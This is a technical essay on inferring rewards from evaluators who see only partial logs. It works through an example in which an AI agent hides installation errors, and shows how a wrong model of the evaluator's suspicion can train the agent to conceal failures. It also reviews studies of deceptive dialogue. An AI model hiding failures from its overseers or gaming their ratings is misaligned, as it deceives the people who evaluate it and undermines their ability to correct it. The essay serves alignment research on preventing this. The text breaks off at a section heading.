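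Complete records can separate an evaluator's suspicion that the agent hid a failure from their dislike of hidden failures. The developer shows the evaluator everything that happened in one episode where the agent quit and in another where it hid a failure. The evaluator has nothing to guess, so the gap between the two ratings depends only on their values. The gap is 4 points for the first evaluator above and 12 for the second. Both rate the quiet log 3 points below quitting, so the first must believe there is a 3/4 = 75% chance that it hides a failure, and the second a 3/12 = 25% chance.

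This method works only if the evaluator sees what actually happened. If only the developer knows what a quiet log conceals, both evaluators still give the log −2. The method also assumes that people apply the same standards to a complete record as to a log, and that reading complete records doesn't change what they expect. An evaluator who has just read several records of concealed failures will probably trust the next quiet log less.

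Without complete records, a learner can still rank the possible explanations. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and planning habits together, and returns a probability for each combination of beliefs and preferences. In one example, an agent walks past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. The route suggests that the agent likes noodles if it probably believed the shop was open, but gives no information about noodles if it knew the shop was closed. The program's probabilities depend partly on the ranges that the researchers allowed in advance, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

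### Deriving beliefs from expectations

An evaluator who reasons well will interpret a quiet log in light of what they expect from the agent. Let q be the share of episodes in which they expect it to quit after installing the drivers, h the share in which they expect it to install CUDA with errors hidden, and f the chance that an installation fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability that a quiet log conceals a failure:

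p_H = h·f / (h·f + q).

An evaluator who expects hiding twice as often as quitting is 50% suspicious if half of all installations fail, and 90% suspicious if nine in ten fail. One fact about the evaluator's expectations therefore yields beliefs for many situations. If half of installations fail, an evaluator must expect hiding ten times as often as quitting to reach 5/6, the level of suspicion above which the agent learns to log its errors.

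It also yields different beliefs for different logs, which can reduce the ambiguity. Installing CUDA without the drivers always fails, so an evaluator who expects hiding twice as often as doing nothing assigns a 67% probability to hiding when the log is empty, but only 50% when the log ends after the driver installation.

Lang and colleagues give the general method in their appendix. The evaluator starts with a prior over policies, a probability for each way the agent might behave. After each new observation, they update the probability of every combination of policy π and state sequence:

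B(s₀…s_{t+1}, π | o₀…o_{t+1}) ∝ P(o_{t+1} | s_{t+1}) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, π) · B(s₀…s_t, π | o₀…o_t).

The first factor on the right is the probability that the new state produces what the evaluator saw. The second is the probability that the policy leads to that state, and the third is the probability from the previous step. Summing over policies gives a row of B.

This requires an evaluator who knows how the computer works and how it writes its logs, and who calculates correctly. The developer also has to know the evaluator's prior over policies, which may be no easier to learn than the beliefs themselves. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models people who watch an agent similarly. Its algorithm lists every combination of goal and starting state, then reweights each one after every action. Such a list is manageable in a small world, but not for an agent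 that runs hundreds of commands on a real computer.

People reason roughly like this in simple cases. Evans and colleagues showed each of 71 people one of two routes through their small map of restaurants and asked them to explain the agent's behavior. The researchers sorted most of the answers into four kinds of explanation, including false beliefs and plain preferences. For both routes, the three kinds people gave most often were also the three the program rated highest. This is a modest test, since there were only four kinds, and it doesn't show that people's probabilities are close to the calculated ones.

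### Asking evaluators what they think happened

A more direct approach is to ask evaluators both how good the agent's work was and what they think it did. An evaluator who rates the quiet log 3 points below quitting and reports a 75% chance that it hides a failure must consider a hidden failure 4 points worse than quitting. One who reports a 25% chance must consider it 12 points worse. The developer doesn't need a theory of how the evaluator formed the belief, and the belief doesn't have to be rational.

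The method assumes that the probability an evaluator states is the one they used when rating. Many people are unused to stating probabilities, and some may never have considered a hidden failure until the question mentioned it. Asking for the rating first would keep the question from influencing that rating, but it could still influence later ones. The answers also cover only the possibilities the developer thought to ask about.

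A developer can use complete records to check an evaluator's stated belief. Suppose an evaluator reports a 50% suspicion that a quiet log hides a failure and, when shown complete records, rates a hidden failure 6 points below quitting. They should then rate a quiet log 3 points below quitting. If they rate it 4.5 points below, they are rating as if they were 75% suspicious, so the developer can't rely on the stated belief.

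Recent studies of language models give indirect support for asking evaluators what they believe. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Language models predicted the later views reasonably well only when they had each person's own earlier answer. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. But many people didn't change their view at all, so an earlier answer on the same scale was bound to be a good predictor. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), however, found that on an online debate platform, demographics helped more with beliefs about politics and religion, while people's other stated views helped more with sports and entertainment.

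### Fitting a model to known cases

Asking the evaluator about every log would take a lot of work, so Lang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the evaluator's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* defines this model as a function that takes any observation and returns probabilities, so a trained network could replace the table. The training data could be stated beliefs or ratings. To train on ratings, the developer must already know how the evaluator values each outcome, either from complete records or because the evaluator was told how to score it.

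Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this approach to estimate people's beliefs about how a machine responds to its controls. They observed people doing tasks with known goals and found the beliefs that best explained their actions. They could then use those beliefs to infer unknown goals on other tasks. In a study of 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game, the fitted beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

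Reddy and colleagues point out that one known task isn't enough, because the fitted model could be one in which the person expects every action to lead to the best possible result. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain how the person pursues different goals. Learning beliefs from ratings of logs likewise requires more than one set of known values. If a log has four possible explanations, their probabilities have three degrees of freedom, and each rating with known values fixes only one. The developer therefore needs ratings of that log under at least three suitably different sets of values, and could get them by giving evaluators three scoring rules. Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle work without known goals, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

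A flexible model also has to be accurate. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases turn goals into moves on a grid. Learning the biases sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong ones, but the loss from the network's errors was larger than the gain. Neural networks have improved a lot since 2019, so the size of that loss is out of date. Shah and colleagues also assumed that people plan in the same way on similar tasks. This is still a problem because, as they acknowledged, people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. A model of beliefs fitted to short installation logs may therefore not carry over to a long research project.

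An imperfect fitted model can still be useful. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), modeling the person with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength worked better than modeling them as rational apart from random errors. The latter could be worse than inferring nothing.

### Having a language model play the evaluator

A language model could read each log and estimate what an evaluator would conclude from it. This would be inexpensive and work for logs of any kind. This approach assumes that the model misreads logs the way people do, which is a different skill from reading them correctly.

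Tests on opinions are discouraging. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their view. Eight language models played the original poster and judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. The models got 41–46% of their judgments wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. Almost any argument persuaded some models, while others were unmoved even by good ones. But the models agreed with each other much more than with people, so averaging several is unlikely to help much. Every model became harder to persuade when the researchers asked it to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster.

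In the study by Pohl and colleagues, five of the six models showed no overall bias when they had each person's starting view. All six models still made large errors on individual people, averaging 0.64 to 0.90 steps on a five-step scale. The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and couldn't tell which comments people would find convincing. Without the starting views, all six failed. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also found that models misjudge people's starting beliefs. Models that reason at length before answering underestimated people's average agreement with a statement, and the others overestimated it.

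An opinion on basic income is different from a belief about what a log leaves out. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) is closer to the problem. It compared 451 people, who worked with AI agents on 165 tasks and rated them, with 31 simulated users based on language models. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed frustration, and gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did. They might have been too trusting or too easily pleased, and we can't tell which from the ratings. A developer who wants to simulate beliefs should therefore test the simulator against beliefs that people have stated, not only against their ratings.

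### Training an agent to leave accurate beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, have already used simulated beliefs in training, to penalize the agent for causing false beliefs. This requires knowing the facts and the listener's beliefs, but not the listener's values. Belief-aware inference instead takes false beliefs as given and corrects for them.

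They studied conversations between two language models, a speaker with private information and a listener. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house with a known list of features. The others involve nutrition advice, a charity appeal and bargaining over a set of items. A further language model reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes about each feature. The researchers then calculate

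belief misalignment = (final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / number of speaker turns.

The distance adds up the listener's errors over all the features. A speaker can raise it with a false statement or a misleading half-truth. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more misleading speakers.

Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.788 with belief misalignment, 0.738 with the next best measure, which counts any change in the listener's beliefs, true or false, and 0.672 with a simple count of deceptive statements. This supports belief misalignment as a measure of what people call deception. It doesn't show that the estimated beliefs were accurate, because the listener was a language model and nobody measured what a human listener would have believed.

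The researchers then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the house task, using reinforcement learning over whole conversations.

| Model in Abdulhai and colleagues (house task) | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning against belief misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

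The 77.6% reduction is relative to the instruction-tuned version, and the reduction relative to the base model that the researchers started from is 74%. Task reward fell by about a quarter, although it varied widely between conversations. An honest model should lose some task reward, since a buyer who learns that a house has no garage may rightly decide not to visit. But a penalty on false beliefs alone can also encourage overjustification, because it rewards informing the listener no matter how much that hurts the task. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations achieved a smaller reduction with no loss of task reward.

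Li and colleagues object that both this method and the belief matrix need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for the open-ended tasks that agents perform. They were arguing for a competing method, but their objection is sound for the house task, where the researchers wrote the list of features and decided which were true. An agent that repairs software can mislead its evaluator about thousands of things, and it gets no penalty for misleading them about anything missing from the list. A language model could write a longer list, or its internal representations might replace the list, but the developer would still need to know the truth about each item.

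### Beliefs change as the agent learns

Whatever its source, a belief model describes evaluators at one moment. Their suspicion depends on how often they expect the agent to hide errors, and training changes how often it does. Reddy and colleagues assumed that a person's beliefs stay fixed, which they considered reasonable for someone who has had some practice on the same machine. But an agent's behavior changes from week to week during training.

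A learner with an outdated model of evaluators' beliefs infers that their values have changed when only their trust has. Suppose that evaluators value a success at 1, a visible failure at −4 and a hidden failure at −5. At first they believe that a quiet log hides a failure with probability 5/6, so they rate it −4. The agent then learns to log its errors, and as evaluators come to trust it, that probability falls to 1/3 and their rating of a quiet log rises to −1. A learner that still assumes 5/6 infers from the new rating that a hidden failure is worth −1.4. It wrongly concludes that evaluators prefer hidden failures to visible ones, and trains the agent to hide them.

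If suspicion instead rises from 1/3 to 5/6, the learner values a hidden failure at −14 and discourages hiding more than it should.

The ideal evaluator in the analysis by Lang and colleagues is at the opposite extreme. This evaluator always knows the agent's exact policy and so rates it correctly on average. In the proof, averaging the evaluator's beliefs over all the logs the policy produces gives the policy's real distribution of trajectories. The evaluator wouldn't need the logs, because they could work out the policy's value from the policy alone.

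Even this ideal evaluator is right only on average. Suppose an agent quits half the time and otherwise installs with errors hidden, succeeding in half of those attempts. One in three quiet logs then comes from a hidden failure, so the evaluator values a quiet log at −1. That is 2 points too low when the agent quit and 4 points too high when it hid a failure. Quitting is twice as common as a hidden failure, so the errors cancel, and the average rating is 2, the policy's true value.

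Ordinary training, however, rewards individual trajectories. Hiding errors appears to earn 0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · (−1) = 5 points, compared with 3.5 for logging them, so the next round of training moves the agent toward hiding. The evaluator's suspicion rises to match only after the agent has changed. Correct averages would prevent this only if the evaluator compared whole policies and knew each of them exactly.

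Simulating the changes in advance is also difficult. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each simulated round starts from slightly less realistic beliefs than the one before, until the model uses beliefs that no real person holds. A developer who relies on stated beliefs would have to collect them again for each substantially new version of the agent, and interpret each rating using the beliefs the evaluator held at the time.

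## How errors in the belief model distort the inferred reward

Any belief model a developer can build is an approximation, and it becomes less accurate as evaluators' trust in the agent changes. A learner with a slightly wrong model attributes ratings to beliefs the evaluator didn't quite hold. In the installer example, a modest error of this kind is enough to make the correction teach the agent to hide its failures.

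### How too much assumed suspicion teaches hiding

Suppose the learner already knows what quitting and a successful installation are worth, for instance from complete records, so the only unknown is how bad a hidden failure is. The evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a quiet log hides a failure and considers a hidden failure 6 points worse than quitting, so they rate the quiet log 0.5 · 6 = 3 points below quitting.

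The learner can work out the 3 points from the ratings, but it has to assume the 50%. If it assumes a suspicion of q instead, it infers that

gap between quitting and a hidden failure = 3 / q.

A visible failure is 5 points worse than quitting. The learner gets this figure right whatever it assumes, because a log with an error message has only one explanation. Once q exceeds 3/5 = 0.6, the inferred gap falls below 5 points, and the learner values a hidden failure above a visible one. Success is worth the same either way, so the agent learns to hide its errors. With even odds of success, the inferred values are as follows:

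| Assumed suspicion q | Inferred value of a hidden failure | Installing, errors hidden | Installing, errors logged | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −9 | 1.0 | 3.5 | To log errors |
| 0.5 (correct) | −5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | To log errors |
| 0.6 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Either |
| 0.75 | −3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | To hide errors |
| 1 | −2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | To hide errors |

In the last row, the learner attributes the whole rating to a hidden failure and assigns hiding a value of 4.5, the same value naive reward inference gives. The mistake is undetectable from the ratings, because the wrong suspicion and the wrong gap together fit every comparison perfectly.

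The distortion depends on the ratio of assumed to true suspicion. If the true suspicion is p and the assumed suspicion is q, the inferred gap is 6p/q, and hiding looks better than logging once q is more than 1.2 times p. For an evaluator who is 5% suspicious, an overestimate of more than one percentage point is enough. For an evaluator who is more than 5/6 suspicious, the threshold lies above 1, so no overestimate can make hiding look better. But with such an evaluator the agent already learns to log its errors under naive inference, so the evaluators for whom the correction is needed are the same ones for whom an overestimate can make it fail.

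The more the evaluator dislikes concealment, the more the learner can overestimate suspicion before the agent learns to hide failures. If the evaluator subtracts r extra points for a hidden failure, the learner can overestimate suspicion by a factor of up to 1 + r/5 before this happens.

### No direction of error is always safe

A cautious developer might assume that evaluators are more trusting than they seem. This works in the calculation above because the agent still logs its errors.

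In the NumPy example, the same policy backfires. An evaluator who is 50% confident that a quiet log means a silent success rates such a log 0.5 · 5 = 2.5 points above stopping after Python. A learner that assumes 70% confidence infers that a silent success adds only 2.5/0.7 ≈ 3.6 points. It correctly infers that a verbose success adds 4 points, because the verbose log leaves no doubt about what happened. The agent therefore learns to use verbose logging. This happens whenever the assumed confidence is above 62.5%.

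In both examples, the learner gives too much probability to the outcome whose value it is trying to infer, so the inferred value is too close to that of the alternative. Giving that outcome too little probability pushes the two values too far apart, which can also do harm. Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident of a silent success and the learner assumes 45%. The learner then infers that a silent success adds 10 points instead of 5. If an installation succeeds only one time in ten, attempting it with default logging is worth 0.1 · 5 − 0.9 · 1 = −0.4 points, so the agent should stop after Python. With the inflated value, the attempt appears to be worth +0.1 points, so the agent makes it.

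Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the evaluator's suspicion also depends on which values the learner already knows. Suppose a CUDA installation has a 10% chance of success, the evaluator is 90% suspicious that a quiet log hides a failure, and the learner knows that a hidden failure is worth −5 but has to infer the value of quitting. The evaluator rates a quiet log −4.4. A learner that assumes 70% suspicion infers that quitting is worth (−4.4 + 0.7 · 5)/0.3 = −3, although its true value is 1. An installation with errors logged is worth −2.5, so the agent makes a pointless attempt to install CUDA. Underestimating suspicion therefore leads to overjustification here.

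A developer can't avoid the problem by deliberately assuming too much or too little suspicion, but can test how much it matters. If the agent's best behavior is the same for every plausible level of suspicion, the developer doesn't need the exact figure. In the first calculation, a plausible range of 0.4 to 0.55 would be narrow enough, but a range of 0.4 to 0.7 would be too wide because the best behavior changes somewhere between 0.55 and 0.7.

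### A guarantee for small errors

Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief matrix causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred return. Let B be the evaluator's true belief matrix and B + Δ the one the learner assumes. The learner chooses the return function G̃ whose expected values under the assumed beliefs come as close as possible to the evaluator's real ones. If the size of Δ is at most ρ, then

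‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · K · ‖G‖.

The double bars around a return function stand for its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all trajectories. The size of Δ is the greatest length that it can give to a vector of length 1. The multiplier K depends on the true beliefs and on which returns a reward can generate, but not on the error. The proof gives it as

K = (M/m²) · (12 · M²/m² + 1),

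where M is the largest factor by which averaging with B can change the length of a return function, and m is the smallest. A small m means that some change to the returns barely affects the ratings, typically because it concerns an outcome that evaluators consider unlikely. If m is zero, the change doesn't affect the ratings at all, which is ambiguity. As m gets small, K grows roughly as 1/m⁴, so halving m makes the multiplier about 16 times larger.

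In the installer example, errors in the belief model matter more when the evaluator thinks an outcome is unlikely. If the evaluator is 50% suspicious and the learner overestimates that suspicion by one percentage point, the inferred gap falls from 6 points to 5.9. If the evaluator is 5% suspicious, the same mistake reduces it from 6 points to 5. In the second case the learner divides a small deduction by a small probability, so even a small error in the probability has a large effect.

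The theorem also implies that, for every policy, the inferred expected return differs from the true one by at most ‖G̃ − G‖. The policy with the highest inferred return therefore has a true expected return at most 2‖G̃ − G‖ below that of the best policy.

The bound is very loose as a practical guarantee. In the sensor example from the same paper, where the sensor reports the agent's action correctly two times out of three, M is 1 and m is 1/3, so K is 981. The proof also requires ρ to be below about 0.027, and at that limit the theorem allows an error 27 times as large as the return function. Lang and colleagues give a simpler bound for cases with as many observations as trajectories. Its multiplier here is 18, which is still pessimistic. If the learner assumes the sensor is right 70% of the time, it infers a gap of 2.5 points between the two actions instead of 3. Its estimate for each action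 is off by 0.25 points, while the simpler bound allows an error of 2.7.

Long tasks make the bound looser still, because they have more possible trajectories and ‖G‖ adds up over all of them. With a million possible trajectories worth about 1 point each, ‖G‖ is 1,000, and even a product ρ · K of 0.001 permits an error of 1 point on a single trajectory. The theorem is useful because it rules out a sudden breakdown. If the ratings determine the return under the true beliefs, a developer who keeps improving the belief model will eventually get an accurate return.

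It offers no such assurance for large errors, and naive inference amounts to one.

The theorem also doesn't apply when the true beliefs leave the reward ambiguous, as they do in the installer example if the learner doesn't know the value of quitting. A tiny error in the assumed beliefs can then make the learner wrongly certain. Suppose the evaluator is 50% suspicious both of a log that ends after the drivers and of an empty log. They rate the first −2 and the second −3, and the 1-point difference is what the drivers are worth. The learner can't tell from these ratings how bad a hidden failure is. But suppose it assumes 51% suspicion for the first log and 50% for the second. Under these beliefs, a hidden failure worse than quitting would have lowered the first rating slightly more than the second. The ratings differ only by the value of the drivers, so the learner concludes that a hidden failure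 is exactly as good as quitting. It values both at −2, as naive inference does, and trains the agent to hide its errors.

The same learner also amplifies noise by a factor of 100, because it divides by the difference of 0.01 between the two suspicions. If it misestimates the difference between the two ratings by 0.06 points, the inferred gap changes by 6 points. The developer therefore needs to check both that the assumed belief matrix leaves no ambiguity and that it isn't close to a matrix that leaves some.

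### Errors in a model of how people act

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies a related problem, in which a learner watches a person perform a task and infers a reward from their actions. The learner uses a model of how people act on what they want, and this model can be wrong in any way, including about the person's beliefs. The paper measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

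Their first result is that even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close as you like to the model, in every situation and for every reward. Yet the learner's squared error in inferring this person's reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards it considers. The observed actions are the ones this person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

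In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter near 1 favors high numbers, and one near 0 favors low numbers. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that if their parameter is below 0.001, they overrate a tiny range of numbers around 1 by a factor of a billion. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behavior hardly differs from the model's predictions. But when the person chooses 1, the learner infers a parameter near 1, although the true one is near 0.

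Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk would have to affect exactly the observed actions. That is reasonable for someone demonstrating a task, but less reassuring when a learned reward trains an agent. Training searches for behavior whose learned reward is too high, so the agent can find an error even if nobody put it there deliberately.

The second result is a bound that rests on two assumptions. One is that the data would identify the true reward if the model were correct, which excludes ambiguity. Hong and colleagues call this assumption strong and make it in order to study model error separately. The other is that behavior is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under these assumptions,

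expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence,

where the average covers the situations that the person actually encounters.

With unlimited data, the learner finds the parameters that best predict the person's behavior. At the true parameters, its model predicts less well than a perfect model would, and the shortfall is the KL divergence. Changing the parameters can't improve the predictions by more than that shortfall. Because the model is strongly log-concave, its predictions get worse with the squared distance from the best-fitting parameters, so the true parameters can't be far from them. This version of the argument needs only the learner's own model to be log-concave, which a developer can check.

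The bound is tight in the installer example, where even a small disagreement does harm. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers a quiet log to a visible failure 88% of the time. A learner that assumes 60% suspicion would predict 80% at the true values, a KL divergence of only 0.022. If the learner knows that the gap is between 5 and 6 points, the bound allows its estimate of the gap to be off by about 1.08 points. The actual error is 1 point, which is just enough to make a hidden failure look as good as a visible one.

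Sensible behavior can violate log-concavity. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares on which moving up from the center is the best choice when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. The constants can also be enormous. For a person with false beliefs about the effects of their actions, the KL divergence is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² · (largest error in those beliefs),

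where γ sets how much later rewards count. With the five actions and the γ of 0.98 that they use in their own experiments, the belief error is multiplied by 25,000 times the largest reward.

Their experiments were more encouraging than these constants. In three small gridworlds, simulated people moved past lava and a less valuable stopping point toward a goal of unknown value. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated that chance, and others cared too much about immediate rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, the learner inferred the landing pad's position from simulated players who misjudged their engines or were still learning to play. In every case, small differences in behavior led to small errors in the inferred reward.

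The researchers also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then started with a model of near-perfect play and mixed in more and more of the imitated human play. The reward error fell smoothly as the model became more realistic.

These tests were favorable in two ways. First, the learner had to infer only one number in each test, so it couldn't confuse one unknown value with another, which is the main danger when several trajectories share a log. Second, the model of the real players improved by moving straight toward the right answer, whereas a developer who corrects one mistake may introduce another.

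The reward error rose fastest in the gridworld where a given false belief changed behavior most, so the change in behavior predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did. A developer should likewise judge a belief model by how well it predicts ratings when the evaluators' values are known, and not only by how closely its probabilities match those the evaluators report.

### Errors that build up during an episode

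Small errors can also accumulate when beliefs are updated step by step. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyzes a learner that can't see the true state of its environment. The learner estimates the state from its observations using Bayes' rule and a learned, and therefore imperfect, model of the environment. It then fits a reward to people's comparisons.

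The beliefs in this analysis are the learner's own estimates of the state, not the evaluator's beliefs about what the agent did. The evaluator is ideal and chooses by the sigmoid rule as if they held the beliefs that a perfect model of the environment would give, so no one in this setting is misled by a log.

Zolnouri and Cayci separate the error in the inferred reward into three parts. The first is sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The second comes from errors in the beliefs, and the third from a stabilizing term they add in the analysis to prevent extreme estimates when data are sparse. With their choice of that term, the second and third parts together grow with the square root of the average belief error, so halving them requires beliefs that are four times as accurate. More comparisons don't reduce them. If the average belief error is ε,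 sampling error falls to about the level of the other two parts after a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, and further comparisons bring little improvement.

This complements the theorem by Lang and colleagues, which assumes unlimited comparisons and therefore no sampling error. In the installer example, more ratings would let the learner estimate the 3-point deduction more precisely, but it would still divide that deduction by the wrong level of suspicion.

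To keep belief errors from growing without limit, Zolnouri and Cayci need the environment to "mix", meaning that the past gradually stops mattering. Their condition is

α = (1 − κ_P) · (4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the same action is taken in two different states. It is 0 if some pair of states has no next state in common, and 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one. κ_Φ measures the overlap between the observations that different states produce. When the condition holds, the expected belief error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error added in a single step. In the paper's four-state example, κ_P is 0.71 and κ_Φ is 0.32, so α is 0.88 and the multiplier is about 8.

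The condition is harder to meet when observations are more informative, because an informative observation changes beliefs sharply, and a mistaken model changes them in the wrong way. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

In computer environments, differences between states tend to persist. If one machine has the drivers installed and another doesn't, running the same command on both usually leaves them in different states. κ_P is then zero or close to it, and when κ_P = 0 the condition fails regardless of the observations. A failure can therefore remain in place throughout an agent's run, even if the agent runs hundreds of commands.

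The step from belief errors to reward errors should also apply to evaluators' beliefs, because it uses only the size of the belief error. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that any other source of beliefs could replace theirs if its average error has a known limit. A developer who knew such a limit for a model of evaluators' beliefs could use the same reasoning, provided that evaluators choose by the sigmoid rule. But the resulting bound would be of little use for long episodes, because it grows exponentially with their length. If each step can be worth up to 1 point, an episode of only ten steps multiplies the sampling and belief terms by almost 500 million.

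The stability result does not apply to errors in the belief model. It assumes beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, and evaluators' beliefs may not. It also assumes a model close to the true environment. The learner can estimate the environment from its own observations, but it has no comparable record of evaluators' beliefs, because ratings depend on both beliefs and values.

### Explanations that the model leaves out

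So far, the learner has known every explanation the evaluator considers and been wrong only about their probabilities. In simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan, getting the strength of a person's bias wrong did less harm than getting its kind wrong. The installer example suggests why this might also hold for beliefs. When a quiet log has two possible explanations and the value of one is known, a wrong estimate of the evaluator's suspicion changes the size of the inferred gap, 6p/q, but never its sign. The learner may underestimate how much the evaluator dislikes hidden failures, but it won't conclude that the evaluator likes them.

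If the belief model omits an explanation that the evaluator considers possible, the inferred reward can have the wrong sign. Suppose the evaluator thinks that the log sometimes fails to record a successful installation. On seeing a quiet log, they assign 50% to quitting, 25% to a hidden failure and 25% to an unrecorded success, so they value the log at 0.5 · 1 + 0.25 · (−5) + 0.25 · 11 = 2. A learner whose belief model omits unrecorded successes, and assigns the remaining 50% to a hidden failure, infers that a hidden failure is worth 3 instead of −5. The inferred rewards then rank hidden failures above quitting, even though the model has the right probability of quitting.

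Freedman, Shah and Dragan found a similar pattern in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), which examines robots that are wrong about the options a person was choosing from. Some of these mistakes did no harm on average, but others led the robot to believe the opposite of what it should have.

Comparing ratings of different logs can reveal errors in a belief model, but not an error that scales every suspicion by the same factor. Suppose the learner knows the value of quitting and of the drivers, and the evaluator is 50% suspicious of a log that ends after the drivers but only 20% suspicious of an empty one. The evaluator deducts 3 points and 1.2 points. A learner that assumes suspicions of 60% and 30% divides each deduction by the assumed suspicion and infers a gap of 5 points from the first log and 4 from the second. Both logs conceal the same kind of failure, so the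 gaps should match, and the mismatch shows that the belief model is wrong. If the learner instead assumes 60% and 24%, overestimating both by a fifth, it infers 5 points from each log and cannot detect the error.

Unusual beliefs are not a problem if the model describes them correctly. According to Hong and colleagues, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a learner that knows how a person is irrational can sometimes infer more from them than from a perfectly rational person. Evaluators' suspicions can likewise help the learner infer more when those suspicions differ between logs. To avoid omitting an explanation, a developer could choose a model that can represent everything the true one can, a property Lang and Forré call covering. However, a broader model may leave more of the return undetermined.

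## Modeling beliefs about features instead of whole histories

A belief matrix has a column for every possible history, so no developer could write it out for a realistic agent. An agent that makes just 20 yes-or-no choices has more than a million possible histories, and no evaluator holds a million probabilities in mind. Someone reviewing code is more likely to think that it does the job, that it's hard to read, or that it contains a security vulnerability. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features like these.

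### True and perceived features

Their model has two parts. The ontology gives the true strength of each feature in a trajectory, as defined by the evaluator's own concepts. The belief function gives the strength the evaluator perceives after seeing an observation. A strength can be 0 or 1, a count or a degree, and a perceived strength can also be a probability.

Write λ(s) for the list of true strengths in trajectory s, ε(o) for the list of perceived strengths in observation o, and v for the list of values that the evaluator attaches to the features. Then

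G(s) = λ(s) · v, and the value the evaluator sees in o is ε(o) · v.

The dot means multiplying each strength by the value of its feature and adding the results. If a vulnerability is worth −10 and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance the code contains one, they deduct 5 points.

The belief matrix B is a special case of the feature model. It arises when every state of the environment is a feature, whose true strength is the number of times the trajectory visits that state and whose perceived strength is the number of visits the evaluator expects. The formulas then reproduce the earlier model, in which B averages the sums of state rewards.

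Using fewer features makes the model manageable, but it assumes that trajectories with the same features have the same value. This assumption can help in the installer example, where the ratings couldn't show whether a successful installation was worth more with errors hidden or with errors logged. If the evaluator cares only whether the drivers and CUDA work, both kinds of success have the same features, so every learner must value them equally. If the evaluator also cares whether errors are hidden or logged, the simpler model is wrong.

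### When ratings determine the return

The ratings determine the return if the perceived feature lists span the true ones. In other words, for every trajectory s, there must be observations o₁ to o_n and weights a₁ to a_n, which can be negative, such that

λ(s) = a₁ · ε(o₁) + … + a_n · ε(o_n).

This is enough because multiplying both sides by v turns the left side into G(s) and the right side into a weighted sum of ratings. The learner can therefore calculate the value of a trajectory that the evaluator always misjudges, as long as it can write that trajectory's true features as a weighted sum of features the evaluator perceived elsewhere.

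If the condition fails for some trajectory and the evaluator's values could be anything, the return is ambiguous, because some change to v alters that trajectory's value without changing any rating. This corresponds to the ambiguity theorem for whole histories.

Comparisons determine ratings only up to a shared constant. With features, that constant can matter because it would affect an agent that adds two valuable features differently from an agent that adds one. One remedy is to include an observation in which the evaluator perceives none of the features, such as an empty file. That observation has a value of zero, which fixes the constant.

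### A vulnerability that the evaluator misses

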